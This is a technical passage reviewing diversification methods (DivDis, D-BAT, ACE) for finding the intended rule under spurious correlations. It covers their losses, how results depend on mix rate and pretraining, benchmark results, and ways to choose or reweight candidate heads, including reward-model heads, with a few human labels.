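| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Vehicle or animal | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Even with one head for each feature, the best head for the hardest feature was barely better than chance. A developer who wanted that feature would not have found a useful classifier among the four heads.

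### D-BAT: contradicting the earlier models

*Agree to Disagree*, which appeared at about the same time as DivDis, describes D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains separate models one after another. The first gets standard training, and each later model must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabeled inputs.

The justification comes from a worst case. The developer does not know the intended rule $h^*$, but assumes that it fits the training data. Let $D_T(h, h')$ be the share of target inputs on which the rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree, and let $\mathcal{F}^0$ be the set of rules that fit the training data perfectly. The error of the first model, $h_1$, then has an upper limit:

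$$D_T(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h \in \mathcal{F}^0} D_T(h_1, h)$$

A second model that fits the training data but disagrees with the first as much as possible on new inputs is an estimate of the rule on the right-hand side. It is a natural alternative to try if the first model turns out to be badly wrong.

To train the second model, $h_2$, the algorithm repeats three steps while keeping the first model fixed:

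1. Compute the second model's usual loss on a labeled training example.
2. Compute a penalty for agreeing with the first model on an unlabeled input $x$.
3. Multiply the penalty by a weight $\alpha$, add it to the loss, and adjust the second model to reduce the sum.

For a task with labels 0 and 1, let $p_1(y \mid x)$ and $p_2(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to label $y$. The penalty is

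$$A(x) = -\log\big(\, p_1(0 \mid x)\, p_2(1 \mid x) + p_1(1 \mid x)\, p_2(0 \mid x) \,\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.20. For a third or later model, the algorithm averages the penalty over all earlier models.

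In a simplified case, *Agree to Disagree* proves that the second model will learn the other feature. Suppose color and shape are both binary and always match the label in training, and the first model has learned color exactly. On unlabeled inputs where color is 1 and shape is 0, the first model predicts 1, so the second model minimizes the penalty by predicting 0. Where color is 0 and shape is 1, the second model minimizes the penalty by predicting 1. Its prediction therefore equals the shape on these inputs, as it does on the training data.

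The proof assumes that the first model has learned a single clean rule, but in the square, standard training learns the diagonal. A second model that contradicts the diagonal throughout the two missing quadrants would be right on half of the points there, so its accuracy on the target inputs would be 75%, the same as the first model's. Neither model would have learned the intended rule. Daniels and colleagues give this as one reason D-BAT does poorly on data where the learner has no strong preference for one feature.

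The D-BAT paper reports that training all the models together to avoid this problem was unstable and tended to produce more complicated rules. Joint training could also lose the simple rule that standard training finds, which the method is meant to keep because the simplest rule is sometimes the intended one.

D-BAT was tested on natural images and on three artificial datasets in which the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label. In the first artificial dataset, each digit has its own color, and the intended rule is to read the shape. The other two pair a digit with a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and the intended rule is to classify the picture. The table gives test accuracy for single models.

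| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabeled inputs like the test inputs | D-BAT, other unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The last column covers the case where the developer cannot get unlabeled inputs like those the model will receive in use. For the vehicle task, the researchers replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabeled set with animals and other objects, and most of the gain disappeared. For the colored digits, they trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 as unlabeled inputs. Standard training scored 27.1% in that version, so the gain was still large. Gains were small on the ordinary version of Waterbirds (from 86.0% to 88.7%) and on photographs of household and office objects (from 50.4% to 51.1%).

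These figures are for the better of two models, which the researchers picked by accuracy on labeled validation images. In the artificial datasets, the spurious feature in those images was random. Training the models to disagree produced the alternative model, but the researchers used labels on disambiguating examples to identify it as the better one.

D-BAT and DivDis performed similarly on Camelyon17, scoring 88.8% and 90.4% with the same unlabeled validation images. The two research groups chose their final models differently, so the small difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

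The weight $\alpha$ needs careful tuning, and the D-BAT experiments used values from 1 down to one millionth. If the unlabeled inputs are close to the training data and the first model already handles them well, a large weight causes the second model to make mistakes. Gradient descent also cannot directly maximize a count of disagreements, so methods like D-BAT minimize a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with the substitutes in two related methods, a model can be optimal for the substitute, even in the limit, without having the greatest possible disagreement. They did not prove this for D-BAT's penalty, but that penalty has no formal guarantee either.

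Later work has tried to do without a separate unlabeled set. The D-BAT researchers tried making one by slightly altering training inputs until two models disagreed. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because imperceptible changes are enough to make deep networks disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that doesn't need the extra data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to disagree on blurred copies of training images while still classifying the clear images correctly. Its aim is to flag unfamiliar inputs, and disagreement helps with that even if no head has learned the intended rule.

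### ACE: disagreeing on selected inputs

In ordinary use, the candidate rules agree on many target inputs. Both rules label a cow on grass as a cow, for example, so training the models to disagree about it can only make one of them worse. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to train the heads to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most. The developer supplies $\bar{r}$, an assumed lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of target inputs on which the rules disagree.

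With two heads and two labels, ACE repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Train both heads on the labeled examples in the usual way.
2. For each unlabeled input $x$, compute the probability that the heads answer 1 and 0, which is $p_1(1 \mid x)\, p_2(0 \mid x)$, and the probability that they answer 0 and 1, which is $p_1(0 \mid x)\, p_2(1 \mid x)$.
3. Select the $k$ inputs with the highest value of the first probability (the set $S_{10}$) and the $k$ inputs with the highest value of the second (the set $S_{01}$).
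4. Treat those combinations of answers as if they were correct labels, and train the heads to give them with more confidence.

The number $k$ is half of $\bar{r}$ times the number of unlabeled inputs in the batch, rounded down. With 64 inputs and a lower bound of 0.5, the algorithm selects 16 for each combination, and with a lower bound of 0.1 it selects 3. The loss on the unlabeled inputs is

$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\frac{\lambda}{k}\Bigg[\sum_{x \in S_{10}} \log\big(p_1(1 \mid x)\, p_2(0 \mid x)\big) + \sum_{x \in S_{01}} \log\big(p_1(0 \mid x)\, p_2(1 \mid x)\big)\Bigg]$$

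where $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose the first head gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 on some photograph, and the second gives it 0.3. The first combination then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the second 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If 0.42 is among the $k$ highest values, training moves the first head toward 1 and the second toward 0. An input outside both sets has no effect on this part of the loss, so the heads are free to agree on it.

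At the start of training, small differences between the heads are mostly due to chance. ACE therefore raises the lower bound gradually from zero, so that it first selects the inputs with the clearest disagreement. When one kind of disagreement is much more common than the other, as in Waterbirds, a variant of ACE ranks both kinds in a single list instead of selecting equal numbers of each.

Training a head to be confident on the selected inputs also pushes its boundary away from them and into regions with few examples, because a head is usually unsure about inputs close to its boundary. Daniels and colleagues expect such gaps to separate the concepts people use, in which case the heads should learn those concepts and not blends of them. This assumes the data has such gaps, and the square with evenly spread points has none in its missing quadrants. In their own version of the square, the points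 form a tight cluster in each quadrant.

In the paper's tests, ACE matched or beat the two older methods when the lower bound suited the data. Two of the paper's six authors work at Aligned AI, the company behind HappyFaces. Aligned AI partly funded the research, and a patent on ACE is pending. The authors therefore have a commercial interest in the comparison, and other developers may need permission to use the method.

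### What stops a head from inverting another

The square lets us compare the three losses directly. In the table, the first predictor always follows "$x_1$ is positive", and the target inputs cover all four quadrants evenly. The figures for DivDis and ACE are for fully confident predictors, while those for D-BAT are for predictors with 90% confidence, because D-BAT's penalty is infinite when two fully confident models agree.

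| Second predictor | Share of target inputs with disagreement | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: average penalty | ACE: zero loss on target inputs with a lower bound of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule | 0% | 1 bit | 1.71 | no |
| The inverse of the same rule | 100% | 1 bit | 0.20 | yes |
| "$x_2$ is negative" | 50% | 0 bits | 0.96 | yes |
| The diagonal | 25% | 0.19 bits | 1.34 | no |

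Only DivDis gives its best score to the useful pair alone. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the inverted rule, and ACE's loss is zero for both pairs, so these two methods have to rely on the labeled data to prevent inversion. Half of the target points in the square lie in the same quadrants as the training points, so a predictor that inverted the rule there would also misclassify the training points.

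That protection disappears if a model can tell the two sets of inputs apart. For example, if images from a new hospital have a slightly different tint, a second model could follow the old rule on images with the training tint and invert it on the others, without learning anything new about tumors. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges this limitation and reports that larger networks needed a smaller $\alpha$ because they found such shortcuts more easily. Daniels and colleagues likewise warn that ACE's heads may disagree based on unrelated features.

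DivDis has a different weakness. *Agree to Disagree* argues that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, using a version of the square whose unlabeled points lie only in the two missing quadrants. The two rules give opposite answers to all of those points, so their mutual information is at its maximum, and minimizing it selects the diagonal as the second rule. In the original experiment by Lee and colleagues, the unlabeled points covered all four quadrants, and minimizing mutual information selected the right pair. The results are consistent because the mix rate is 1 in the *Agree to Disagree* version and 0.5 in the original. When the mix rate is 1 and there are only two labels, the inverse of the spurious rule gives the intended answer to every target input.

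## What decides whether the intended rule is among the candidates

A person can pick out the intended rule only if diversification has produced it. Whether it does depends on how often the candidate rules disagree on the unlabeled inputs and on which rules the network can easily learn.

### A mix rate of 10%

Suppose a developer has 100 unlabeled photographs of cows and camels, and classifying by animal gives a different answer from classifying by landscape for 10 of them.

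| | Pasture | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45 | 5 |
| Camel | 5 | 45 |

The correct pair of predictors is one that always follows the animal and one that always follows the landscape. The mutual information between their answers is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

DivDis pushes this quantity toward zero, so it penalizes the correct pair. If one head follows the landscape, the quantity can reach zero only if the other head disagrees with it on 50 photographs. Even if those 50 include all 10 mismatched ones, the second head names the wrong animal in the other 40, so its accuracy is at most 60%, compared with 90% for the landscape rule.

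D-BAT penalizes the correct pair on the 90 photographs where the rules agree. If both models are 90% confident, the average penalty is 1.56, but it falls to 0.20 if the second model instead inverts the landscape rule everywhere. Inversion increases the loss on the labeled training data, so the result depends on how much weight the developer gives to disagreement.

ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 selects five photographs for each kind of disagreement. The correct pair of rules disagrees on exactly those ten, so its loss on the unlabeled photographs is zero. With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE selects 25 of each kind. The correct pair agrees on 20 of each 25, so ACE penalizes it too.

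Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two rules. Under D-BAT, the correct pair has the lowest possible loss only at a mix rate of 1. Under ACE, it does whenever the lower bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. Under DivDis, it does only when the mix rate equals

$$r^* = q_1(0)\, q_2(1) + q_1(1)\, q_2(0)$$

where $q_i(a)$ is the share of target inputs to which rule $i$ gives label $a$. If either rule gives both labels equally often, $r^*$ is 0.5. It can be quite different when the labels are unbalanced. In one version of the celebrity photographs, one rule gives label 0 to 92% of the target inputs and the other gives it to 20%, so $r^*$ is 0.75.

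The correct pair must have the lowest loss, but that is not sufficient. Standard training, which has no disagreement term, also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, but it gives two copies of the landscape rule the same loss.

### Which rule each loss recovers

Benoit and colleagues had already proved a similar result for the two-dimensional square, where the intended rule is "$x_1$ is positive". They assume that the first model has learned "$x_2$ is negative" exactly, and that the second model's boundary is a straight line through the center. They compare D-BAT with a sequential version of DivDis, which trains a second model against a fixed first one. They vary the mix rate by changing how many of the unlabeled points lie in the two training quadrants.

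The table shows the second rule that minimizes each method's loss, with its accuracy over the whole square.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled points | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "$x_1$ is positive" (100%) | the diagonal (75%) |
| 0.75 | "$x_2$ is positive" (50%) | a boundary at 56° (83%) |
| 0.5 | "$x_2$ is positive" (50%) | "$x_1$ is positive" (100%) |

At a mix rate of 1, DivDis selects the diagonal, which disagrees with the first rule on half of the unlabeled points. For a mix rate $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the boundary makes an angle with the horizontal axis of

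$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{2r - 1}{r}$$

The intended rule's boundary is at 90°, so DivDis reaches it only when $r$ is 0.5.

The D-BAT column assumes fully confident models, for which any agreement carries an infinite penalty, so the second model inverts the first even though this misclassifies the training data. Real classifiers are less confident, and when Benoit and colleagues trained linear ones on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the intended rule toward the inverted one as the mix rate fell. Small neural networks gave similar results, and at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5 D-BAT made them misclassify training points. The proof does not cover the original DivDis, which trains both heads together, but in experiments it also recovered the intended rule at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed it at 1.

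The same pattern appears in images. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. At a mix rate of 0, both methods performed no better than chance, because nothing in the unlabeled images could separate the two rules. Neither choosing the best disagreement weight for each mix rate nor training more predictors changed the pattern.

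The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the intended attribute was hair color and the spurious one was gender. The table gives average accuracy.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled photographs | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at the predicted rate, but only one or two points better than at the other nonzero rate. The 30-point drop is therefore a warning of what can happen, but it isn't typical. Average accuracy can also hide larger changes in the worst group.

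### Many different rules can all be wrong

Training more predictors may not solve the problem of an unknown mix rate, because Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone cannot guarantee that one of the predictors is right. For $N$ target inputs with two possible labels, there can be $2N - 1$ rules that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the target inputs and none doing better than chance.

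With four target inputs, the result is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the intended answers are 1, 1, 0, 0. These seven rules all differ from one another on at least two inputs:

| Answers to the four inputs | Number correct |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The proof takes these answers from the Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ strings of length $N$ in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string preserves these distances and can always make one string match the intended answers. The other $2N - 1$ strings then differ from those answers in at least half of their positions.

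This proof assumes a model flexible enough to give any combination of answers to new inputs. It shows that such a set of rules exists, but not that training will find it. Real networks learn some rules far more readily than others, and Benoit and colleagues tested whether diversification overrides that tendency. They labeled images according to a rule, trained two networks on the labels from different random starting weights, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. High agreement means that this kind of network learns the rule readily.

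On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, agreement was 0.83 for the intended rule and 0.63 for a rule that labeled the new images at random. The rules found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, nearly as high as the intended rule, but their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The two diversification methods had found rules that were natural for the network but were not the intended one.

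### The starting model matters as much as the loss

Pretraining can add the intended rule to the candidates. On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights reached a worst-group accuracy of 28.9% with DivDis and 25.3% with D-BAT. Networks first trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, reached 81.3% and 59.1%. The agreement scores hardly changed, so the rules suited the learner in both cases, but pretraining changed which rules suited it.

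Benoit and colleagues then compared ten starting models on two datasets. The first, Office-Home, contains pictures of household and office objects. Models are trained on product images and clip art and tested on photographs. The second is the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for six of the models. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and ViT is a Transformer for images.

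| Starting model | Office-Home: standard training | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds: standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
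| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

For each method and dataset, the best starting model beat the second best by 10 to 21 points. No model was best on both datasets. The ViT pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, but with DivDis it reached only 22.7% on Waterbirds. ImageNet performance was also a poor guide to choosing a starting model. The MAE model ranked first on ImageNet but was well behind the best model in all four comparisons.

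Diversification helped much more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Office-Home, with the best starting model, D-BAT scored 3 points higher than standard training and DivDis scored 5 points lower. On Waterbirds, both methods more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. DivDis still scored below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues had turned off its random alterations of the training images and used a different copy of the dataset, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

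Extra predictors did not make up for a worse starting model. With MoCo-v2 on Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. D-BAT's second model, trained from the ViT, scored 57.2%, while its third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%. Accuracy fell when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of DivDis heads to as many as 64. They suspect that averaging the disagreement loss over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to optimize.

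However, going from two heads to four did help on the collages with four predictive features.

### The best model depends on the unlabeled data

The mix rate is defined for a pair of rules, so the mix rate that matters for D-BAT depends on which rule the first model learns. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this with two architectures, an MLP (a simple fully connected network) and ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50). The intended rule sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They also constructed two spurious rules, one that the MLP tends to learn and one that ResNet18 tends to learn.

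All three rules agreed on the roughly 12,000 training images. The researchers kept these images fixed and prepared two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled images. In the first set, the MLP's rule always disagreed with the intended rule, while ResNet18's rule disagreed half the time. In the second set, the two spurious rules swapped roles. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy.

| Unlabeled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
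|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always disagrees with the intended rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's rule always disagrees with the intended rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

As the result for the square predicts, each architecture did well when the mix rate between its default rule and the intended rule was 1, and was close to chance when that rate was 0.5. When the researchers gradually changed the unlabeled images from one set to the other, one architecture's accuracy rose steadily while the other's fell.

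The researchers designed this reversal using what they knew each network would learn, so a developer is unlikely to meet such a clean case. The result was milder for a second pair of architectures, where a ViT scored 76.4% on the set that favored it and 68.1% on the other. The experiments also used only D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to behave similarly, but found it hard to design the same test for it because it trains its heads together.

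### When the mix rate is unknown

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to need only a lower bound on the mix rate. They tested it on six completely correlated datasets at true rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, measuring how accurately the two heads recovered both rules compared with standard training. DivDis performed best at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had found. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its performance fell as the rate rose. With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

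A low bound is therefore safe in theory, because it never penalizes the correct pair. It works less well in practice because it requires little disagreement, and a bound of zero requires none. Raising the bound gradually during training reduced the damage from setting it too high. The sweep used one kind of network for all the image datasets and another for all the text datasets, so it does not show whether ACE is less sensitive than the older methods to the choice of starting model.

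Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where a few training images show birds on the wrong background. Both heads learned from the bird labels alone, and the researchers used test labels to choose which head to treat as the bird classifier. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst-group accuracy |
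|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

ACE beat DivDis most clearly on the background, by 18 points. Its 3-point lead in worst-group accuracy on birds is well within the variation between runs. On this evidence, a developer who wants only the bird classifier has little reason to prefer either method, although ACE's results varied less.

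D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose sharply, to 89.6%, when Daniels and colleagues gave one model background labels and the other bird labels. They think the first model then learned a cleaner background rule, which made disagreeing with it more useful for training the second model.

A developer can also try to estimate the mix rate from ACE's loss on held-out data. ACE averages its loss over the inputs it selects, so the loss should stay about the same as the lower bound rises, until the bound passes the true mix rate. In the cow and camel example, a bound of 0.2 makes ACE select ten photographs for each kind of disagreement when only five exist, so the correct pair has a high loss on the five extra photographs for each kind. The developer can therefore train with a range of bounds and keep the highest one before the loss clearly rises.

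This gave a very strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on photographs of birds and celebrities. But it is hard to decide what counts as a clear rise. Daniels and colleagues call their choice of cutoff ad hoc. They made it after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracy, which a developer would not have. The procedure also takes many training runs.

Even with a correct lower bound, the heads can still disagree because of an unrelated feature, like the tint of the hospital images. Suppose 10 of the 100 photographs were taken at night, five with cows on pasture and five with camels on sand, and all the training photographs were taken by day. If one head always follows the landscape, and the other follows it by day but gives the opposite label at night, the pair fits the training data and has zero loss under ACE with a bound of 0.1, as the correct pair does. Daniels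 and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a further penalty on differences between the network's internal representations of training and target inputs, which might make it harder for a head to use a cue such as darkness.

### Choosing the inputs, the model and the loss

Unlabeled inputs from actual use show what the model will face, but candidate rules may rarely disagree on them. At a mix rate of 1%, a batch of 64 inputs usually contains no disagreement. The standard version of ACE with a bound of 0.01 would select nothing from such a batch, and it needs 200 inputs to select one of each kind. If a conflict test has identified the likely spurious rule, the developer can look for more inputs that break it, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Those inputs should otherwise resemble the training data, because any other difference gives the heads an easier way to disagree.

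A small random sample of labeled target inputs helps estimate the mix rate. If the default model follows the spurious rule closely, its error rate on the sample is an estimate of how often the spurious and intended rules disagree. For example, ten errors in 100 inputs give an estimate of about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate is unreliable if the default model learns a blend of rules, as it does in the square.

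An estimate of the mix rate makes it easier to choose a loss. D-BAT suits unlabeled inputs on which the default rule is almost always wrong, and DivDis suits inputs on which the two rules are close to independent. ACE is better when the developer can justify a minimum mix rate but not an exact one. Benoit and colleagues also suggest combining the losses according to the estimated rate, but did not try it.

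The developer should choose the starting model together with the unlabeled inputs, and compare several models on labeled disambiguating examples, because a model that worked on an earlier dataset may fail on the next one. This search can take a lot of compute, since even one round of training models to disagree on new inputs is computationally demanding, according to *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Benoit and colleagues propose giving each candidate a different architecture or form of pretraining, so that they do not all depend on one model's tendencies.

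Most of this evidence comes from a few image benchmarks with conspicuous spurious cues. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes the cues in Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs as low-dimensional and shifting strongly between training and use, which makes them easier to handle than subtle changes spread over many features. The paper analyzes other methods for removing spurious correlations, but diversification may also have difficulty with subtle cues, because they give the heads a weaker signal about where to disagree.

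## Choosing between candidate rules by asking people

Once diversification has produced several candidate rules, a person can choose between them by labeling examples on which the rules disagree, such as a cow on sand. The developer first has to find those examples among the unlabeled target inputs.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

Lee and colleagues find such examples with the heads that DivDis has trained. Their procedure, *active querying*, has four steps:

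1. Run every head on every unlabeled target input.
2. Rank the inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, where $f_i(x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to label 1.
3. Ask a person to label the $m$ inputs at the top of the ranking.
4. Keep the head that agrees with the most labels.

With more than two heads, inputs that split the heads evenly rank higher. If ten confident heads split five to five, 25 pairs disagree, and the label counts against five heads. If they split nine to one, only nine pairs disagree, and the label may count against just one head.

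Lee and colleagues asked for 16 labels in most of their experiments. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one label was enough to find the better of two heads, while random questions took about 32. But random questions have the practical advantage that people can answer them before anyone has trained the heads.

The same researchers compared DivDis with two ways of training on labeled target examples, using the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. One method adds mismatched examples to the training set, and the other retrains only the last layer of a standard model on a small set balanced across groups. DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128. It had the advantage of unlabeled target inputs, but the other two needed someone to sort their examples by spurious attribute. Four labels can be enough for DivDis because it uses them only to choose between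 two rules the network has already learned, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it a new rule.

### How many labels a choice takes

At a mix rate of 0.1, the candidate rules disagree on one target input in ten, so people must label about ten random target inputs to get one informative label. At a mix rate of 0.01, they must label about a hundred.

Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are always enough. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the gap in target error rate between the best head and the second best, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. The number of labels is

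$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

If one head always follows the intended rule and the other always follows the spurious one, the gap equals the mix rate. With two heads, a mix rate of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 877 labels. With twenty heads and the same gap, it gives 1,337, so the number of heads matters much less than how often they differ.

The formula is conservative because it estimates each head's error rate separately and allows for every head being imperfect. In the simple case, one correct label on an input where the heads disagree is enough to choose between them, and labeling 29 random inputs gives a 95% chance of including such an input.

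People also make labeling mistakes. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right about each input where the heads disagree, so the developer can keep the head that matches most of the labels on those inputs. Suppose each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the mix rate is again 0.1.

| Labels on disagreement inputs | Chance that the majority favors the wrong head | Random labels needed on average to get that many |
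|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 50 |

The low figures in the middle column depend on the errors being independent. Three people looking at the same blurred photograph may all misread it, so labeling three different photographs once each is safer. Extra labels do not correct an error that all the evaluators share.

The vote only shows which head is better, and one head wins even if neither follows the intended rule. The developer should therefore label a separate random sample of target inputs and check the winning head's error rate on it.

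### Letting a single model choose the questions

Besides diversification, another way to find informative inputs is *active learning*, in which a model selects the unlabeled examples that people will label, usually those it is least sure about. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether a single model can find disambiguating examples this way. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small labeled set and had it predict labels for a larger pool. They then added the inputs on which its top answer had the lowest probability to the labeled set, with correct labels, fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on the enlarged set, and repeated.

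Their four datasets each had too few examples of some important kind.

| Dataset and task | What was scarce | Accuracy gain over random questions | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | birds on the wrong background | +11% | 5 times |
| Treeperson: is there a person in the photograph? | people near trees, buildings without people | +2% | 1.6 times |
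| iWildCam: species in wildlife-camera images | rare species | +9% | 1.8 times |
| Amazon: star rating from a review's text | low ratings, rare product types | +1% | 1.3 times |

The last column compares how many labels each approach needed to match the final accuracy achieved with random questions. On Waterbirds, most of the gain came from pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds, where accuracy rose by 25%. The model selected these pictures far more often than chance, although nobody had specified that backgrounds mattered. When Tamkin and colleagues varied the share of matched pictures from 50% to 95%, the benefit grew as mismatched ones became rarer.

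Networks that started from random weights did no better when they chose their own questions than when the questions were picked at random, and sometimes did worse. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On the wildlife images, choosing questions did not help a model pretrained on the smaller version of ImageNet, but it did help two models pretrained on a larger version.

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant attributes *linearly separable*, meaning that a linear classifier can read them from the network's internal activations. They trained such classifiers to identify which of the four combinations of bird and background a picture showed. Average accuracy was 40% for the pretrained network and 31% for the untrained one, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference fits their explanation, but 40% is low, and they did not test whether separability causes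 the better questions.

Relying on one model's uncertainty is also risky under complete correlation. A model that has learned to look only at the background may be as confident about a duck on land as about a sparrow on land, so choosing questions by its uncertainty would never pick the duck. Two heads that use different features would disagree about the duck. The Waterbirds pool in these experiments also had the ordinary 5% of mismatched pictures, so the correlation was never complete. On tissue images and satellite photographs, which look little like the pretraining data, choosing questions by uncertainty did no better than random choice or did worse.

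### Reweighting many candidates

Choosing a single rule is wasteful when there are many candidates and people have answered only a few questions. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) instead keeps all the candidates and adjusts how much weight each one gets.

They work mainly with *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and learn from pairs in which a person has marked the better response. People disagree about what makes a response better, so the same pairs can support several rules. The researchers attach 100 heads to one network and add the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network to each head, which helps keep the heads different. They then collect a few labeled pairs from the intended user or task and give head $k$ the weight

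$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of those pairs the head gets wrong. The final score is the weighted average of all the heads' scores.

Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. After five answers, a head with no mistakes counts about 20 times as much as a head with three. One wrong label therefore cannot eliminate a good head, whereas with cross-entropy it can reduce a confident head's weight almost to zero, because that loss has no upper limit. In a test on questions that a model should refuse to answer, ten labeled pairs raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when the method counted mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used cross-entropy.

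RewardBench is a collection of tests that measures how often a reward model prefers the better response. The table shows overall accuracy for two reward models, with the labeled pairs drawn separately from each test.

| Weighting | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Reweighted with 1 answer | 86.5% | 94.3% |
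| Reweighted with 5 answers | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| Reweighted with 10 answers | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains are small, and the smaller model needed five answers just to match its starting point. The last row shows that the heads could be combined in better ways than the ones found with ten answers.

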